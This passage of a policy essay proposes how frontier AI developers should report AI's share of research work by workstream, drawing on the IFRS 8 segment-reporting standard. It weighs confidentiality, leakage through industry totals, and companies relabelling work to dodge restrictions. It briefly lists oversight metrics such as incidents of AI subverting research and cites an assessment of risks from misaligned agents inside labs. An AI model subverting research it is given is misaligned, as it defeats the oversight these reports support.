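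Cost is a weaker objection. Chan and colleagues expect frontier companies to track computing power meticulously already, and HR departments know who is on which team. The main new expense would be recording staff hours by workstream. If all 1,000 technical staff spent ten minutes a week labelling their time, this would take about 167 hours a week, roughly the work of four full-time employees. Software that classifies existing logs could do much of this labelling. OpenAI has already sorted its agents' output into more than sixty types of task, which is harder than sorting it into six workstreams. The work would be a greater burden for a small start-up, so a law should apply only to large frontier developers.

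### Who chooses the categories

Company accounts provide a useful precedent. Investors in a company that makes both aircraft engines and washing machines want to know which business earns the money. The international accounting standard IFRS 8, which took effect in 2009, therefore requires listed companies to report results by segment. Companies use the same segments they use to manage themselves, which are the parts of the business whose results their top decision-maker regularly reviews. The previous standard, IAS 14, defined segments by products and services and by geography.

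IFRS 8 lets investors see a company as its managers see it, and the figures cost less to produce because managers already use them. But two companies in the same industry can report segments that nobody can compare. A law on research automation would face the same choice between comparability and convenience, and there are three main designs:

- **Common categories:** every company uses the same workstreams, with the same definitions.
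- **Management's categories:** each company reports by the divisions it uses to run itself.
- **Fixed core plus detail:** every company fills in a few common lines, then divides them further in its own way.

Common categories allow comparison only if they are precisely defined. Suppose two identical companies each have the pretraining and post-training code shown in the form, plus mid-training code equal to 2% of those lines, and AI wrote 80% of the mid-training code. The company that counts mid-training as pretraining reports that AI wrote 44% of its pretraining code, while the one that counts it as post-training reports 20% for pretraining. A rule on where to count mid-training would remove the difference. But AI development changes faster than regulations do, so a list of categories fixed by law could soon have no sensible place for a new stage of training.

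The categories a company's managers use can change with the work. They are also harder to distort, because a company that misclassified its work to impress outsiders would confuse its own managers. But a company that runs all its research as one unit would have only one research figure to report, and after every reorganisation, new figures would not be comparable with earlier ones unless the company restated those.

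A fixed core with company detail is the best of the three designs. The core categories could be pretraining, post-training, evaluation and safety, and shared infrastructure, plus a remainder for everything else. A regulator would define these categories and review them every year or two. Each company could subdivide them as it liked, provided it showed how its own categories add up to the core ones. IFRS 8 similarly requires companies to reconcile their segment totals with the figures for the whole company.

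Applying the size tests in IFRS 8 to workstreams would be a mistake. Under these tests, a company must report a segment separately if its revenue, profit or loss, or assets reach 10% of the combined total. If the reported segments bring in less than 75% of the company's external revenue, the company must report more segments. It can combine smaller segments in an "all other" line.

If the 10% test were applied to lines of code, the invented company would have to report only product code and shared infrastructure separately. Together they make up 77% of the lines, so the company could combine pretraining, post-training, evaluation and research infrastructure into a single entry with an AI share of about 63%.

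Pretraining would pass if staff hours or computing power also counted, but a smaller team could still fail. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 technical staff work on pretraining, and its share of computing power drops to 8% because the company has no large training run this quarter. Pretraining then fails all three tests. Those 20 people might hand the design of the next training run over to agents in that same quarter, which is the kind of change the report should show.

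Size tests suit investors because a segment with little revenue, profit and assets usually has little effect on the company's value. But a small pretraining team can determine what a company's next model can do, so every company should fill in the core lines, even for small teams.

### Who should see the figures

The public, a government agency and outside assessors do not all need the same figures. Chan and colleagues rated how sensitive each of their fourteen metrics is, based mainly on what the metric could reveal to rivals and how it might damage a company's reputation.

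| Sensitivity | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Low | AI's results on research tests; staff surveys on AI use and productivity |
| Low to moderate | Comparisons of AI, people and mixed teams; tests of oversight systems; tests for misaligned behaviour; gains in computing efficiency; how researchers spend their time |
| Moderate | Computing power's share of research spending |
| Moderate to high | Defects in AI's work by level of review; incidents of AI subverting research; researcher headcount and performance; lists of what AI may do without approval |
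| High | AI's role in high-stakes decisions; how the company divides its computing power |

By these ratings, computing power is the most sensitive column on the form. Staff hours reveal roughly how many people work on each workstream, so they are probably about as sensitive as headcount. Chan and colleagues do not rate AI's share of code by workstream, but they warn that detailed breakdowns of researchers' time are more sensitive than broad ones because they can expose a company's priorities or weaknesses. The same probably applies to detailed breakdowns of AI's share of code.

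Companies will object that a breakdown gives away trade secrets. Anthropic made this argument when METR assessed how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

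A UK parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a December 4 letter, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, declined to provide the unredacted report or the omitted information. White acknowledged that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

Anthropic's reason for withholding the evidence is partly commercial, but it also concerns the public interest. If the evidence explained how to speed up AI research, publishing it could speed up the whole industry, which many people asking for the figures want to avoid. That is a good reason to withhold methods, but a much weaker reason to withhold a rounded percentage, from which rivals could learn where automation is working but not how to achieve it.

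Even a percentage has some value to a rival. If a company learned that a competitor's agents wrote 80% of its pretraining code, it would know this was possible and might invest more to match it. But companies already advertise such achievements when it suits them, as OpenAI did when it announced that one of its models had helped post-train another. The board that wrote IFRS 8 rejected an exemption for companies that feared competitive harm, because companies could have used it to avoid the standard altogether. The board also thought rivals usually had other sources of information.

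Companies may be more protective of evidence about research speed than of evidence about safety. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the risks from misaligned agents inside their own operations. METR wrote that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two assessments addressed different questions.

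If companies reported confidentially to a government agency, the agency could compare them without rivals seeing the sensitive columns. Chan and colleagues recommend this approach for four metrics, including the distribution of computing power and AI's role in high-stakes decisions. The agency would need staff who understood the figures, and OpenAI warns in its blueprint against giving CAISI new duties faster than it gains staff and funding. The public would also have to trust a government that may have conflicting goals of slowing AI development and staying ahead of other countries.

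Outside assessors can examine the logs behind a figure and check whether a company's public statement matches its private one. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speed-up just below 2 in the private version of its August report and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public version's statement that the factor was below 2 was defensible, but readers could not tell how close to 2 the estimate was.

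But assessors depend on the company for access, and the METR case shows that a company with broad redaction rights can leave the public with a conclusion and little of the evidence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would include embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Such a law could also limit redactions, for example by letting companies withhold descriptions of methods but not the AI shares on the common form.

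The best arrangement would use all three levels of access. The public would get the weights and AI's share for each core line, rounded to the nearest 5 points. The government would also get staff hours and computing power. Assessors would check both against the logs and have the right to say publicly if a published figure was misleading. Delaying publication by six months would make the figures less useful to rivals, but AI's abilities can change a lot in that time, so the government should get its copy immediately.

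Small teams also raise a privacy problem. If a pretraining team has five members and publishes an average, four of them could pool their figures to work out the fifth's. Rivals might also use detailed staffing data to decide whom to recruit. A sensible rule would be to merge any group of fewer than ten people with a neighbouring workstream in the public version, but report it separately to the government and the assessors.

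To keep pretraining's staff hours private, the invented company would also have to withhold either a second line in that column or the total. If it published the rest of the column, anyone could subtract the other five lines from 480,000 and get 57,600.

### Industry totals

The same subtraction weakens another proposal for protecting trade secrets. Chan and colleagues suggest that confidential reporting could use industry-wide aggregates. For instance, a government might publish the total computing power that frontier companies use for pretraining, without giving any company's share. This works well in an industry with hundreds of firms, but only a few companies develop frontier models.

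With two companies, it gives no protection at all from the rival. If the published total is 100 units and one company knows that it used 60, the other must have used 40. With three companies, each learns the sum of its rivals' figures:

rivals' sum = industry total − own figure

Suppose the three companies used 60, 35 and 5 units. The largest learns that its rivals used 40 in total. If it already believes that the smallest used no more than 10, it can conclude that the second-largest used between 30 and 40. Two companies that shared their figures could calculate the third's exactly.

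Averages of AI's share have the same weakness. If three companies have an average share of 70% in pretraining, a company whose own share is 20% can work out that the other two average 95%. Neither can exceed 100%, so both must be at least 90%.

Having more companies report would help conceal each one's figure, but less than one might expect from their number. Four took part in METR's pilot, and six signed the White House accord. If all six reported, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn only the sum of the other five. But if two of them did most of the industry's pretraining, those two could still estimate each other's figures fairly well. Statistical offices often withhold a total when it has too few contributors or when one dominates it, and a regulator that did the same might have nothing to publish.

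Totals also hide differences between companies that the public needs to know about. If AI's share of pretraining work is 90% at one company and 20% at five others, the simple average is about 32%, which doesn't show that one company has automated nearly all of that work. It would be better to publish each company's figure in a broad band, such as 75–100%. This would conceal the exact figures from rivals but still show the public which company was ahead.

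### Moving work between categories

A breakdown is easier to manipulate than an average, because a company can change the figure for one workstream by moving work to another. It has little reason to do so while the figures are only for information, but it has more reason when a workstream's figure can trigger a restriction.

Anthropic has already adopted a small restriction of this kind. It has committed not to use a new frontier model on "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" for the first 14 days after training it (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Häggström considers two weeks far too short. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

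The restriction as quoted does not cover safety research or product work, so its effect depends heavily on which projects count as capability research. A post-training researcher who wants the new model's help on day three could describe her project, perhaps accurately, as an attempt to make the model follow instructions more safely. A 90-day wait would give her and her managers a much stronger incentive to describe it that way.

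A limit on AI's share would create a similar incentive. Suppose a law restricts any company where AI writes more than half of the pretraining and post-training code, and AI writes 60% of that code at the invented company. Pretraining and post-training make up 8% of the company's lines, so the AI-written part is 4.8% of all lines. The company then reclassifies some data-processing scripts, equal to 2% of its lines and written entirely by AI, as research infrastructure. AI's share of the remaining training code is 2.8/6, or about 47%, and the restriction no longer applies.

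Moving people has the same effect on measures of time. The form's 57,600 pretraining hours represent 120 people. If their agents together run for the equivalent of 360 workdays each day, the ratio is 3 agent-workdays per human workday. If the company transfers 40 infrastructure engineers to the pretraining team on paper but still counts their agents under infrastructure, the ratio falls to 2.25.

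Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation because they fear government intervention. The form would reveal some of this understatement. In the example with the scripts, the training code's weight falls from 8% to 6% and research infrastructure's weight rises by the same amount, so anyone comparing the two quarters would see that work had moved. Restated figures would also prevent the company from presenting the drop as a real change. A law could require companies to list and explain every large transfer between categories.

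Assessors could check a random sample of projects to catch mislabelling that the totals do not show. If a company has mislabelled one project in ten, a sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. The assessor would still have to recognise the error, which is easier with access to the code and the people who wrote it than with only a project title.

Restrictions could also depend on how fast a company's models improve overall, which relabelling scripts from one workstream to another would not change. Anthropic's own threshold for dramatic acceleration depends on this rate, and Cotra reports that the company's stock-market filing said it "may imminently meet" that threshold. The breakdown by workstream could then help to explain the acceleration without itself triggering a restriction, so companies would have less reason to distort it.

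A waiting period still needs some categories, because it has to allow some uses of the new model and forbid others. But a company could enforce it through access controls rather than rely on researchers' descriptions of their work. It could block the new model from all training code and research clusters by default, then grant exceptions to named safety projects. An assessor could compare the list of exceptions with the access logs.

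### One figure for training work

A simpler law might require only the company-wide average and AI's share of pretraining and post-training combined. In the invented company, these would be 82.5% and about 39%. A reader would still see that AI does much less of the work that produces new models than the average suggests.

The jump in AI's share of pretraining code from 20% to 80% barely moved the company-wide average, but it would raise the second figure, for training as a whole, by 22.5 points, from about 39% to 61%. The company would not have to decide whether mid-training belongs to pretraining or post-training. The combined team would be larger, so the figure would be less likely to expose individuals, and rivals would learn less about the company's priorities.

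The figure would not show where the change happened. The same rise to 61% could come from post-training going from 50% to 86% while pretraining stayed at 20%. The figure also would not show whether AI is helping safety teams as much as capability teams, and that comparison is one of the strongest reasons to want a breakdown. Because only one boundary would matter, a company that wanted a lower figure would know which work to move across it.

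A third figure, for evaluation and safety, would fix the most serious of these omissions with little extra work. A first law could require companies to publish all three figures and give assessors the full form in confidence. The assessors could then test whether the finer categories work at several companies before lawmakers decide whether to require separate public figures for pretraining and post-training.
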